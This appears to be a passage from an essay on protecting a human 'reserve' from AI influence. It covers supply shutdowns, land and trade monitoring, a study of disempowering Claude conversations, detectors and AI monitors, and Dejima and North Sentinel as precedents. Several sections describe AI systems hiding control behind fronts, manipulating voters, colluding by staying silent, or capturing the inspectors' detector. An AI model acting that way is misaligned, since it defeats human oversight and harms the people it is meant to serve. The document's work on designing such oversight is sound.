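A supplier may have to stop even if it is willing to continue. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

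The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow, found only minor flaws that were already known, and gave users only what they could get from other public models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

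Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to let the government test future models before release. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid a long fight. This is the kind of unequal dependence Hirschman described, since the shutdown hurt Anthropic far more than it hurt the officials who ordered it.

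Users had little basis for predicting the next one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the online journal Lawfare, noted that by October the government had drawn up a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The message for foreign customers, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), was "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

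The damage was limited because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, or to rival companies' models, which could do much of the same work. Someone who used Fable 5 to write software worked somewhat more slowly for three weeks. A hospital would have fared much worse that June if its only treatment for a disease had come from one system.

The duty to continue essential supplies, suggested earlier, would not have prevented this if it bound only the supplier. A reserve needs the duty to bind any authority that can give the supplier orders as well, and it needs the supplier to be able to cut off some customers without cutting off others. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. An AI company that served every province through one system could likewise end up cutting off all of them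 in a dispute with only one.

### Ways to survive a stoppage

Stockpiles are the quickest safeguard to set up. They work for things that keep, such as grain, spare parts and many drugs, and they give people time without requiring any skill. They don't work for services that people use as they are produced, such as medical advice or control of a power grid. The closest substitute is to run a copy of the software on computers inside the reserve. The copy would slowly go out of date, and whoever drafts the promise would have to specify whether it counts as an AI system entering.

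Local production lasts longer but usually costs more, since people import things mainly because outsiders make them better or cheaper. A small plant that runs all the time is more useful than a large one kept idle, because its staff stay in practice. But if the plant depends on imported machines, the supplier can cut off spare parts instead of the drug.

Using several suppliers is cheaper. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, and the chances are independent, both stop in only 1% of years. If one authority can stop both, the figure is closer to 10%. In the weeks around the Anthropic shutdown, a model from its rival OpenAI also had a two-week restricted release, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Both companies answered to the US government. A reserve should therefore count suppliers by who can stop them, so that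 ten companies using one launch route or one source of power count as one.

Human skills take longest to rebuild, and people lose them without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which can be years before it does. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its training in navigating by the stars once satellite positioning was universal, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam the satellites. That took only a few hours of lessons, but keeping surgeons in practice would mean letting them operate on some patients whom a remote system would treat better. Those patients should at least know this and agree to it.

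The strictest safeguard is to limit outside supply in particular sectors. A province might let outside systems design its films and furniture but keep them out of the daily running of its water, power, payments and vote counting. The limits would then cover the services people could not do without for even a week. Keeping outside systems out can also harm people, because one might spot a contaminated reservoir sooner than the local engineers. A cap on outside supply is therefore often better than a ban. For example, a water company could take outside advice as long as its own staff can run the pumps without it.

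Hirschman proposed moving the power to stop trade from individual nations to an international body. On a reserved Earth, AI companies could deliver essential goods to depots run by humans, who would decide who gets them. A company could then no longer punish a single province by withholding goods. It could still stop delivering to everyone, but that would cost it more and be more conspicuous.

### Matching stocks to replacement time

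How much a province should store depends on how long it would take to replace the supply. Suppose it uses 100 crates of an imported drug a month, has 600 in store, and would need 18 months to build a factory to make its own. If deliveries stop, the stock runs out after six months, and patients go short for the next twelve. The supplier can demand almost anything during that year, and everyone knows this from the day deliveries stop.

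A small local plant and rationing both stretch the stock. It lasts for

months = crates in store ÷ (monthly use − monthly local output).

With a plant making 40 crates a month, the stock lasts 600 ÷ 60 = 10 months. If doctors also cut use to 70 crates a month by reserving the drug for the patients who need it most, the stock lasts 600 ÷ 30 = 20 months, which is longer than the factory takes to build.

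| Local output (crates a month) | Use (crates a month) | Stock lasts (months) | Replacement takes (months) | Shortage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 0 | 70 | 8.6 | 18 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 70 | 20 | 18 | None |
| 40 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

In the last row, the province has the same plant, stock and rationing, but so few of its engineers still know how to build a factory that training new ones adds a year. Counting the crates would not reveal this loss of skill.

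The province could also store 1,800 crates, enough for 18 months at full use, instead of planning a factory. If pharmacists use the oldest crates first, each crate will wait 18 months before anyone opens it, so the drug must keep at least that long. If it spoils after 12 months, part of any stock above 1,200 crates will go bad before it is used.

Requiring a supplier to give notice before it stops deliveries can protect a province as a stockpile does, and it costs less to maintain. With the local plant and no rationing, the stock lasts 10 months, while a replacement factory takes 18 months to build. If the supplier must give eight months' notice and the province starts building immediately, the stock will last until the factory is ready. The treaty could set the notice period for each essential supply at the replacement time minus the life of the stock, and lengthen it whenever the replacement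 time grows. An AI system that keeps its promises would give the required notice, but after the events of June 2026, a careful province would still keep some stock in case the supplier is forced to stop deliveries.

These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of the replacement time. Officials have reason to understate it to avoid paying for a larger stock, as does the supplier, to avoid being bound to a longer notice period. The province could test the estimate once a year by having its engineers close the outside links and make a month's supply from raw materials, with imported stock kept in reserve in case they fail.

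## Measuring and monitoring influence

Closing the outside links for a month would show whether a province can make its own drug. Most other kinds of influence are harder to test. An inspector on a reserved Earth could examine land titles, company ownership, trade shares and prices, how long a supply would take to replace, the decisions officials hand to AI systems, and changes in public opinion. This list runs roughly from easiest to hardest. Land comes first because it doesn't move and most countries already record who owns it.

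### The American farmland register

The United States has tried to track foreign-owned farmland since 1978. A federal law requires foreign people, companies and governments to report purchases and sales of farmland, pasture or forest to the Department of Agriculture within 90 days. Estep, Barnes and colleagues (2026) report in *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Agricultural Land Through December 31, 2024* that foreign investors had an interest in over 46 million acres at the end of 2024, or 3.6% of all privately held agricultural land. A reserve would need much the same register for AI systems.

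That total depends on a weak reporting system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the register worked in *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024). Owners filed paper forms, mostly at one of more than 2,000 county offices. Once a year, staff at headquarters typed part of each form into a spreadsheet. They entered the largest Chinese-linked holding, more than 27,000 acres, twice. One entry gave the month of purchase as 13, and another a negative number of acres. For 918 of 43,000 holdings, the spreadsheet listed no country for the foreign owner.

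A careful clerk could correct most of those mistakes. Owners who never file are a bigger problem, because the department relies on them to report themselves. The deeds are held in more than 3,000 county recorders' offices, and no single system tracks them. When officials compared the register with their farm programme records for Washington State, they found 135 foreign landowners who had probably failed to file. The state had 1,243 known foreign holdings. This method can find only people who have dealt with the farm programmes, so it would miss a buyer who avoided them.

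A nationwide search then found 655 likely non-filers. According to GAO, officials established that nine owed a penalty, 44 no longer had to file and 35 had already filed. GAO gives no outcome for the other 567. Officials also removed 116 records from the register for land that foreigners no longer held.

Owners who ignored the law were unlikely to face a large fine. The department issued 118 penalties in 1998 but only eight from 2012 to 2021, which it blamed on a lack of staff. A fine can reach 25% of the land's value, but most were less than 1%, because officials did not want to discourage owners who had missed the deadline from filing.

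The department has since improved the system. Skadden's *Update On Reporting Requirements For Foreign Agricultural Landholders* (2026) describes an online filing portal announced in January 2026 and another site where the public can anonymously report suspected non-filers. But by the summer of 2026, four of GAO's six recommendations were still open. The department had estimated that the portal and a full public database would cost $36.7 million, or about 80 cents per acre of foreign-held land. Its 2024 budget included $1 million for the work. A reserve's land register could also fail for lack of funding.

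### Who controls the owner

Even a perfect list of land titles would miss much foreign control, because the title to leased land names the landlord rather than the tenant. Miller, Winters-Michaud and Isa found in *Characterizing Foreign Investment in U.S. Agricultural Land, 2022* that leases of ten years or more made up 32.5% of foreign-held acreage in 2022, up from about 20% in 2017. Foreign tenants with leases shorter than ten years do not have to report them.

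Foreign interests are harder to see when companies own other companies. Filers report up to three layers of owners on the American form, but the spreadsheet GAO examined recorded only the first. In GAO's example, a holding has a 51% owner from the Cayman Islands and, one layer up, a 49% owner from Russia. The spreadsheet would list the holding under the Cayman Islands, so readers of the published data would not learn of the Russian interest.

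In June the department proposed a wider test, published in the Federal Register (2026). Any foreign person with decision-making authority over the land, or over the entity that holds it, would count as a "beneficial owner", however small their share. The authority could come from a contract, an understanding or any other arrangement. For example, the directors of a foreign charity that bought a farm would count even though they own none of it. The rule would also cover most leases of a year or more, and rights of way. It was not final as of 2 December 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period* gives 11 December as the new deadline for comments.

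This definition is close to the control test that a reserve would need for human fronts and companies run by AI, but it leaves one hard case. Suppose a farmer owns her land outright, has no debts, and follows an AI system's advice about every field. The system has no formal authority, but it may in practice decide what happens on the farm. An inspector could ask when she last rejected its advice and what happened next. If she rejected it last spring and the only consequence was a smaller wheat harvest, she is probably in control.

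Inspectors don't have to trace every title to find out whether hidden control is common. Suppose AI systems secretly control 2% of the plots in a province. If inspectors pick 300 plots at random and trace the money behind each one, the chance that they find at least one hidden case is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

The sum assumes that a full trace always reveals the controller. A superintelligence might arrange its payments so well that it doesn't.

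### Trade shares and prices

Trade is harder to judge than land because the same volume of trade may be harmless or dangerous, depending on how many suppliers there are. Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is partly named after the same Hirschman who explained how trade gives power. To calculate it, take each supplier's share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

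H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A single supplier gives H = 1, and ten suppliers with equal shares give H = 0.1. The inverse, 1/H, is the number of suppliers with equal shares that would produce the same score.

Suppose five companies supply a province's insulin, with shares of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Then

H = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26,

which is equivalent to 3.8 equal suppliers. Now suppose an inspector learns that the largest company, one of the 20% companies and one of the 10% companies all run copies of the same AI system. They count as one supplier with 70%, and the index becomes

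H = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54,

or 1.9 equal suppliers. The insulin and the labels on it are the same as before. The index is therefore only as good as the inspector's knowledge of who controls each company.

American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. Even a market split equally among five suppliers would exceed that, so a reserve might have to accept a higher limit for drugs that few companies can make.

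The index can also mislead if inspectors apply it to trade as a whole. Suppose a province imports ten drugs of equal value, each from a different company that is its only maker. H is 0.1 across all ten drugs, which looks safe, but it is 1 for each drug, and any of the companies could leave some patients without treatment. Inspectors should therefore calculate H separately for each essential supply. They should also measure shares by quantity, because free medicine would not appear in figures based on spending.

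Inspectors can use prices to estimate how much a supplier gains from a province's lack of alternatives, which shares don't show. A high price alone may reflect high costs, which only the AI system knows, but inspectors can compare what provinces pay for the same thing. If a province with its own factory pays 5 for a crate and one without pays 9, and delivery costs the same, then the difference of 4 is roughly what the supplier charges for the lack of an alternative. A province can also become more dependent while its bills fall, if a company halves its price, local makers close and H rises.

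### Replacement time and delegated decisions

A high index matters when a replacement would take longer to arrange than the stock would last. A province that buys all its hairdryers from one AI company has an index of 1 but no reason to worry. Inspectors should choose the product and date for the yearly drill that measures how long replacement takes, and give little warning so that nobody can prepare.

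Influence over decisions is harder to measure than factories. An inspector can count how often a planning office accepts an AI system's recommendations unchanged. If it accepts 98 out of 100, the officials may have stopped evaluating them, or the recommendations may be good. A fast approval suggests that the official didn't evaluate the recommendation, but an experienced official can approve a simple case quickly.

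Inspectors could test whether officials still review the recommendations they approve by planting errors. They could alter 20 of the next 400 recommendations to include a mistake a competent official ought to notice, such as a school placed on a flood plain, and intercept the approvals before anyone builds. Officials who catch 18 of the 20 are still reading the files, while those who catch only three are signing whatever arrives. The errors have to be ones that humans can recognise, so the test measures attention and ordinary competence. It can't show whether officials would notice a subtle slant in advice from a superintelligence.

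A high rate of delegation does not prove that people have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the transfer of authority to AI systems from the loss of any realistic way to take it back, and argues that each step needs its own evidence. People who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An office that delegates 98% of its decisions but could take them all back in a week may be safer than one that delegates 40% and has lost the staff who understood them. For each listed public decision, an inspector should therefore record who can reverse it, how long a reversal takes, and who would do the work if the AI system stopped.

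### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Changes of opinion are the hardest to inspect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to find harmful influence in real conversations with an AI assistant. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest, which distorts a value judgement. Or the person, too busy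 to write to the council themselves, might send an AI-drafted letter that doesn't reflect their position, which distorts an action.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Doctors have this potential with every patient because they control the prescriptions and explain the illness, but good doctors don't disempower anyone. The researchers rated a conversation's potential to distort beliefs as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They rated the potential to distort value judgements as severe if the user systematically handed moral judgement to Claude, and the potential to distort actions as severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

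One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in fewer conversations, but still in more than 1 in 10,000. At these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

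In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude more often agreed too eagerly with what users already thought than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Many users then built on its agreement. In the other two kinds of conversation, users typically asked Claude to judge their partners or write their messages, and accepted its answers or drafts.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so, and people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false. The figures for potential harm could overstate actual harm, since they include conversations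 that may have harmed nobody.

For a reserve, the study has two more important gaps. It graded each conversation separately, so it would miss an AI system that mentioned shortages slightly too often for ten years if each conversation looked harmless. Its definition also deliberately leaves out most lost skills, such as navigating by the stars. That makes sense for judging whether one person acts on their own values, but the reserve's inspectors would have to count lost skills because they lengthen the time a province needs to replace a supply.

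### A rise without a clear cause

Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. People discussed personal subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to reveal their problems. Or fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about obvious mistakes, because the models made fewer of them, and this left a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. The researchers could not separate these causes. Similarly, the reserve's inspectors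 would often see an indicator clearly rising but have no proof that an AI system was responsible.

Conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted.

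A complaints office would therefore hear from people who had noticed the harm but miss most of those who had not, like the employees with the weaker model in Anthropic's office market. The office is still worth having, because people who regret a message or a sale have useful evidence. But inspectors should not take a year with few complaints as a sign that nothing is wrong, and a sudden rise in satisfaction might deserve a closer look.

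### When most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors run a detector on every exchange between residents and AI systems instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose also that one exchange in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 exchanges, it would catch 99 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 999 others.

| | Manipulative | Ordinary | Total |
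|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are manipulative, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary exchanges that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Although the detector in this example is very good, most of its alarms are false. Ordinary exchanges outnumber manipulative ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With 100 million exchanges a day, the detector would raise about 1.1 million alarms. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 23,000 inspectors working eight hours a day.

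A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. A second copy of the same detector would probably just repeat the first one's mistakes.

Inspectors could also concentrate on exchanges where manipulation is likely to be more common, such as those in the weeks before a vote on opening the reserve. If 8% of the exchanges they checked were manipulative, about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

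Inspectors could also ignore individual alarms and watch the total. If manipulation doubles from 1 exchange in 1,000 to 2, the share of exchanges that the detector flags rises from 1.10% to 1.20%. In a sample of a million exchanges, that is almost 1,000 extra flags, far more than chance would produce. However, the total would rise by almost the same amount if manipulation stayed constant and the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. A new slang word or a fashion for tarot might cause that. To distinguish the two, inspectors would have to keep testing the detector on fresh exchanges that humans had already judged.

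### Towns without AI contact

Inspectors can read conversations to find out what an AI system told people. To find out what those people would have thought without it, inspectors need to compare them with people who have had no contact with AI systems.

Suppose the inspectors give one group of towns access to an AI adviser and withhold it from another. At the start, 40% of people in each group support opening the reserve. Two years later, support is 52% in the towns with the adviser and 45% in the towns without it. Support rose 12 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the adviser's apparent effect is 7 points.

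That figure is correct only if the adviser had no effect on the comparison towns. But people in those towns have cousins in the towns that had the adviser, read the same newspapers and follow the same footballers. Suppose that 2 of their 5 points came from ordinary news and the other 3 from arguments that began with the adviser and reached them through friends. The adviser's true effect in the towns that had it would then be 10 points, 3 more than the comparison showed.

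The error is largest when influence is greatest. If an AI system's arguments spread so well that everyone repeats them, support rises equally in both groups and the comparison shows no effect. Medical researchers have a similar problem with infectious disease. In a trial in Kenya, treating schoolchildren for worms also reduced infection among untreated classmates, so comparing the two groups would have understated the treatment's effect.

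Comparison towns that are more isolated would reduce the spread, but they would be less like the rest of the reserve. A community that has chosen to live without AI may hold unusual views about many things, including treaties. And no town is isolated from national laws or prices that AI systems have influenced.

A better design would vary how many people have access. A lottery might decide whether the adviser reaches 20%, 50% or 80% of a region's residents. If people without access change their minds more in the 80% regions than in the 20% regions, the inspectors can estimate how much influence spreads. This still misses influence that crosses between regions, so the regions should be large and far apart.

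Leaving people out also harms them if the adviser gives good medical help. A fair compromise is to introduce new services everywhere but choose by lottery which towns get them first. The comparison ends when the last town joins, which may be too early to detect a change that takes a generation. Inspectors should at least survey opinions before the first service arrives, because they cannot measure that baseline later.

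### Who does the watching

Human inspectors could not read everything. At five minutes each, the 1.5 million conversations in the Claude study would have taken about 70 people a year to read. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to grade conversations with Claude models, which is a practical way to start. They also published their grading instructions, so other researchers can apply them to other companies' systems. But a reserve that relied on an outside AI system to detect outside influence would create the kind of dependence its inspectors are supposed to prevent.

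The reserve should treat the AI monitor as another essential supply. Inspectors need to know how long it would take to replace and whether they could do some of the work without it. An older, weaker model running on computers in the reserve might be safer than the best one available. It would miss more, but humans would understand it better and nobody outside the reserve could switch it off.

Humans can also check the monitor with surprisingly little reading. Suppose it has been hiding manipulative exchanges, so that 1 in every 1,000 of those it passes as harmless is manipulative. If inspectors read 3,000 of the passed exchanges at random, the chance that they see at least one of these is

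1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work. The check depends on people recognising manipulation when they read it, which gets harder as the AI systems get cleverer.

Whoever reads the conversations also gains power over residents, since many will have told an AI system about their illnesses and marriages. The Claude study avoided some of this danger by using software that grouped similar conversations and gave the researchers summaries. The reserve could use the same method for routine monitoring and require permission from the resident or a court before anyone reads a named resident's conversations.

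Rival AI systems might make better watchers than humans. They could follow arguments too complex for people, and a company that lost customers to a manipulative rival would have good reason to expose it. If ten independent systems notice a breach and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the ten are copies of one model, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance stays close to 20%.

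Rivals may also all prefer to stay silent. Suppose each expects to gain 2 units a year, indefinitely, from keeping quiet about a campaign that will open the reserve. A system that discounts the future at 5% a year would value that gain at 40 units today, so it would need a reward of more than 40 to report the campaign. Inspectors could offer the offender's contracts as a reward, but that would give every rival a motive to invent breaches. Reports should therefore count only if they come with evidence that humans can check, such as a payment record or a transcript, and a company that makes a false report should lose contracts of its own.

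Inspectors can also test whether companies report each other's breaches. They might secretly arrange for one company to commit a harmless breach and see who reports it. If nine rivals could have noticed it and none reported it, the absence of other reports would be very weak evidence that companies were complying.

The simplest measure is for the promise to require disclosure. Each AI system would state every year what land it controls, which supplies it believes people could not replace, and which public decisions it has tried to influence. A system that keeps its promises would answer truthfully, but the promise should still define "control" and "influence", and the disclosures should include doubtful cases.

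### What should trigger a response

Inspectors will rarely be certain, so how much evidence they need should depend on what they do with it. Let p be the chance that a suspicion is correct, C the cost of acting on a false one and L the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a closer look at a suspicious exchange counts as a loss of 1, and missing real manipulation as a loss of 20. A closer look is then worthwhile whenever the probability of manipulation is above about 5%. Since 9% of the detector's alarms are real, an alarm is enough to justify one. Now suppose punishing an innocent company counts as a loss of 20, and letting a guilty one go as a loss of 5. Punishment then requires a probability above 80%, so an alarm alone is far from enough. The treaty should therefore let weak evidence trigger responses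 that take little effort and are easy to reverse, and reserve penalties for strong evidence.

The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever has the information. For example, an AI company should have to show who financed a purchase, because it knows and the farmer's neighbours do not. But nobody can prove that they have never influenced anyone, so companies should promise to provide specific records. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real treaty would have to adjust them after some years of experience.

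| Finding | First response | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained money behind a land purchase | Suspend the transfer | The buyer shows who paid and who can order a sale |
| Index above 0.5 for an essential supply, and stocks that would run out before a replacement was ready | Longer notice period and larger stocks | The supplier shows that customers could switch in time |
| Officials miss more than half the planted errors | Humans take back those decisions for a year | The office shows that its staff can do the work |
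| Flagged exchanges double before a vote, and human readers confirm the rise | Postpone the vote and publish the evidence | Inspectors show the rise; companies supply records of what their systems told people |

If a company can't produce the records, inspectors should assume the missing fact is unfavorable to it, but only when choosing their first response. Otherwise the company would benefit most from keeping no records. Inspectors should be more patient with a small human firm that has lost a file than with a superintelligence that could easily have kept it.

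Opinions need a different rule. Residents should never have to prove that their views are their own. Inspectors should be able to delay a vote once, for a fixed period, and publish what they found, and then the voters should decide. Inspectors should not be able to cancel a result because they think AI systems persuaded the voters. Anyone with that power could overturn any vote by reporting enough influence, and an AI system that wanted to rule the reserve would only need to control the inspectors' detector.

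## Deciding how much contact to allow

The more contact a reserve allows, the more it has to monitor. Inspectors only need to watch the boundary if nothing may cross it, but if any resident may deal with any AI system, they have to watch land, prices, supplies, officials and opinions. A drafter could combine the safeguards discussed so far in many ways, but most combinations resemble one of four arrangements.

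Under a bare territorial promise, AI systems stay out and everything else is allowed. Residents can sell them land, rely on their medicine and ask them how to vote. Most people would probably choose this arrangement because they give up almost nothing at first.

The second arrangement allows everyday contact but bars any transfer of land to AI systems. It also keeps them out of the daily running of a few protected sectors, such as water, policing and vote counting. Landowners lose their highest bidders, and AI systems continue to persuade people much as before.

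Under gated contact, all dealings with the outside go through a few supervised points. For example, a human office might negotiate with AI companies to buy medicine and then pass it on to hospitals, so that residents never deal with the companies themselves.

In a sealed reserve, nothing crosses in either direction, which blocks all four channels. It also keeps out medicine. About 60 million people die each year, and if outside medicine could prevent a tenth of those deaths, sealing the Earth would allow six million preventable deaths a year. People would also lose any income from the outside economy, because dividends could not cross the boundary.

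| Arrangement | Channels it closes | What people give up | What inspectors must watch | How it would probably break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise, open contact | None | Almost nothing at first | Land, companies, prices, supplies, officials and opinion | Lawful deals give AI systems land and essential supplies, and voters then drop the promise |
| Open contact, inalienable land, protected sectors | Purchase of land; dependence in the protected sectors | The best bids for land; some better-run services | Human fronts, unprotected supplies and opinion | AI systems persuade voters to remove the protections one by one |
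| Gated contact | Purchase; much of trade and dependence; persuasion, if messages also pass the gate | Choice, speed and some freedom to talk | Gatekeepers and smugglers | Gatekeepers start to serve the suppliers or themselves |
| Sealed reserve | All four, while the seal holds | Outside medicine, knowledge and income | The boundary | An emergency forces residents to open it when they are too weak to bargain |

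### The gate at Dejima

Japan tightly controlled contact with Europeans for more than two centuries. Its military government, the shogunate, feared Christianity. In 1635 it barred Japanese people from going abroad and those already abroad from returning, and in 1639 it expelled the Portuguese. It let the Dutch stay because they promised not to preach, but in 1641 it moved them to Dejima, an artificial island at Nagasaki. According to the National Diet Library's *Tracing the History*, the island covered about 15,000 square metres, roughly two football pitches, and had one bridge. The 10 to 15 Dutchmen there could not leave freely, and few Japanese could visit.

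Japan was less isolated than this suggests. It also traded with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, and an article from the Japan Economic Foundation points out that many books from the Asian mainland circulated in Japanese towns.

Japanese officials limited how much Europeans could trade and at what prices. In 1685 they capped Dutch trade at 50,000 taels of gold a year, according to Nagazumi (2008). From 1698 a single office in Nagasaki bought all the imports in bulk, at prices that the Japanese side set alone, and sold them on to merchants. The Dutch accepted this because they still made a profit. A reserve could try the same thing by buying all its imports through one human office, provided the AI companies also gained enough to keep trading.

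At Dejima, the Dutch were the dependent side. After Britain occupied Java, the base for their ships, in 1811, the Dutch on Dejima ran short of food and clothing. Japan bought mainly silk, sugar, medicines and other goods that it could manage without for a while. A province that needs a drug only AI systems can make would not have this advantage, however tightly it restricted contact.

Books were harder to control than silk. Two Dutch works on plants and animals, presented to the shogun in 1659 and 1663, went unread in the government library because nobody there knew Dutch. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune allowed imports of books that had nothing to do with Christianity, and he had scholars learn Dutch. The interpreters, who came from about 30 hereditary families and whose job was to negotiate trade, studied medicine and physics and taught what they learned. Japanese doctors translated a Dutch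 anatomy book in 1774, and by 1811 the government had its own translation office. The government remained nervous about where this might lead. According to the National Diet Library, officials found forbidden items in the luggage of the physician Philipp Franz von Siebold in 1828, and in 1839 the government suppressed scholars who had commented on its foreign policy.

A reserve could copy this by letting residents read anything AI systems publish but not hold conversations with them. Going by the British persuasion experiments, replacing conversations with short written messages would cut the persuasive effect by about 30%. People could still read the anatomy book but not ask an AI system questions about it, and for a worried parent, asking questions may be most of the value.

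A reserve could easily repeat one of the gate's weaknesses. Import duties of 65% to 70% stayed in Nagasaki, where they paid officials' salaries and grants to the town, so the gatekeepers' income depended on the trade they were supposed to limit. A reserve should pay its gatekeepers a fixed salary from local taxes.

The other weakness was relying on one supplier for news. Every Dutch ship had to bring a report on events abroad, which only a few senior officials were meant to see. When France took over the Netherlands, the head of the Dutch post, Hendrik Doeff, deliberately left this out. In October 1808 a ship flying the Dutch flag entered Nagasaki and turned out to be a British warship, the *Phaeton*. Its crew took Dutch hostages and demanded supplies. The Nagasaki magistrate had too few troops to refuse, and he killed himself after giving in. A reserve would need several sources of outside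 news, preferably ones with a motive to contradict each other.

### How the gate fell

The Dutch warned Japan in 1852 that an American fleet was coming, but the National Diet Library records no special response. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and returned in 1854 with a larger force that Japan could not resist. DocsTeach's *Treaty of Kanagawa* notes that he won coaling ports and protection for American whalers but did not open Japan to trade.

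Trade took another four years. The 1854 treaty had a most-favoured-nation clause, which, as the Nisei Veterans Legacy Center's *early diplomacy* explains, gave the United States any concession that Japan later made to another country. It also let American consuls live in the ports, and one of them negotiated *The Treaty of Amity and Commerce Between the United States and Japan* of 1858. That treaty opened more ports on fixed dates and let Americans live in them permanently. Japan signed a nearly identical treaty with the Dutch a month later. With more ports open and individual merchants trading freely, Japan no longer controlled entry or bought through a single buyer.

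AI systems that keep their territorial promise can't force Earth to open to trade, as Perry did to Japan with his warships, but a system that never signed could. A most-favoured-nation clause is dangerous even without the threat of force, because it entitles every AI company to any concession given to one of them.

Japan kept its independence, while Hawaii, which had been open to foreign settlers and landowners for decades, lost it. Japan's limits on contact may not explain the difference, because Japan also had around 30 million people, far more than Hawaii. Two centuries of those limits had also left Japan without modern warships, which is partly why Perry could force his way in. The learning that came through Dejima then helped Japan catch up, and in 1855 Dutch officers were already training Japanese sailors on a steamship. Dejima is decent evidence that limits on contact can last against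 a weak supplier, but poor evidence about a strong one.

### The seal around North Sentinel Island

India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people, the Sentinelese, speak a language that nobody else understands. Other Andaman peoples caught diseases from outsiders, and the rights group Survival International estimates that contact reduced the Great Andamanese population by as much as 99%.

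*The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, published in The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette, gave one official, the Chief Commissioner, the power to declare a reserved area, change its limits and settle any dispute about what lay inside it. Outsiders needed a licence to trade there, and he could require them to have a pass to enter. Members of the tribes needed his permission to transfer land to an outsider. The list of reserved islands published in 1957 includes North Sentinel.

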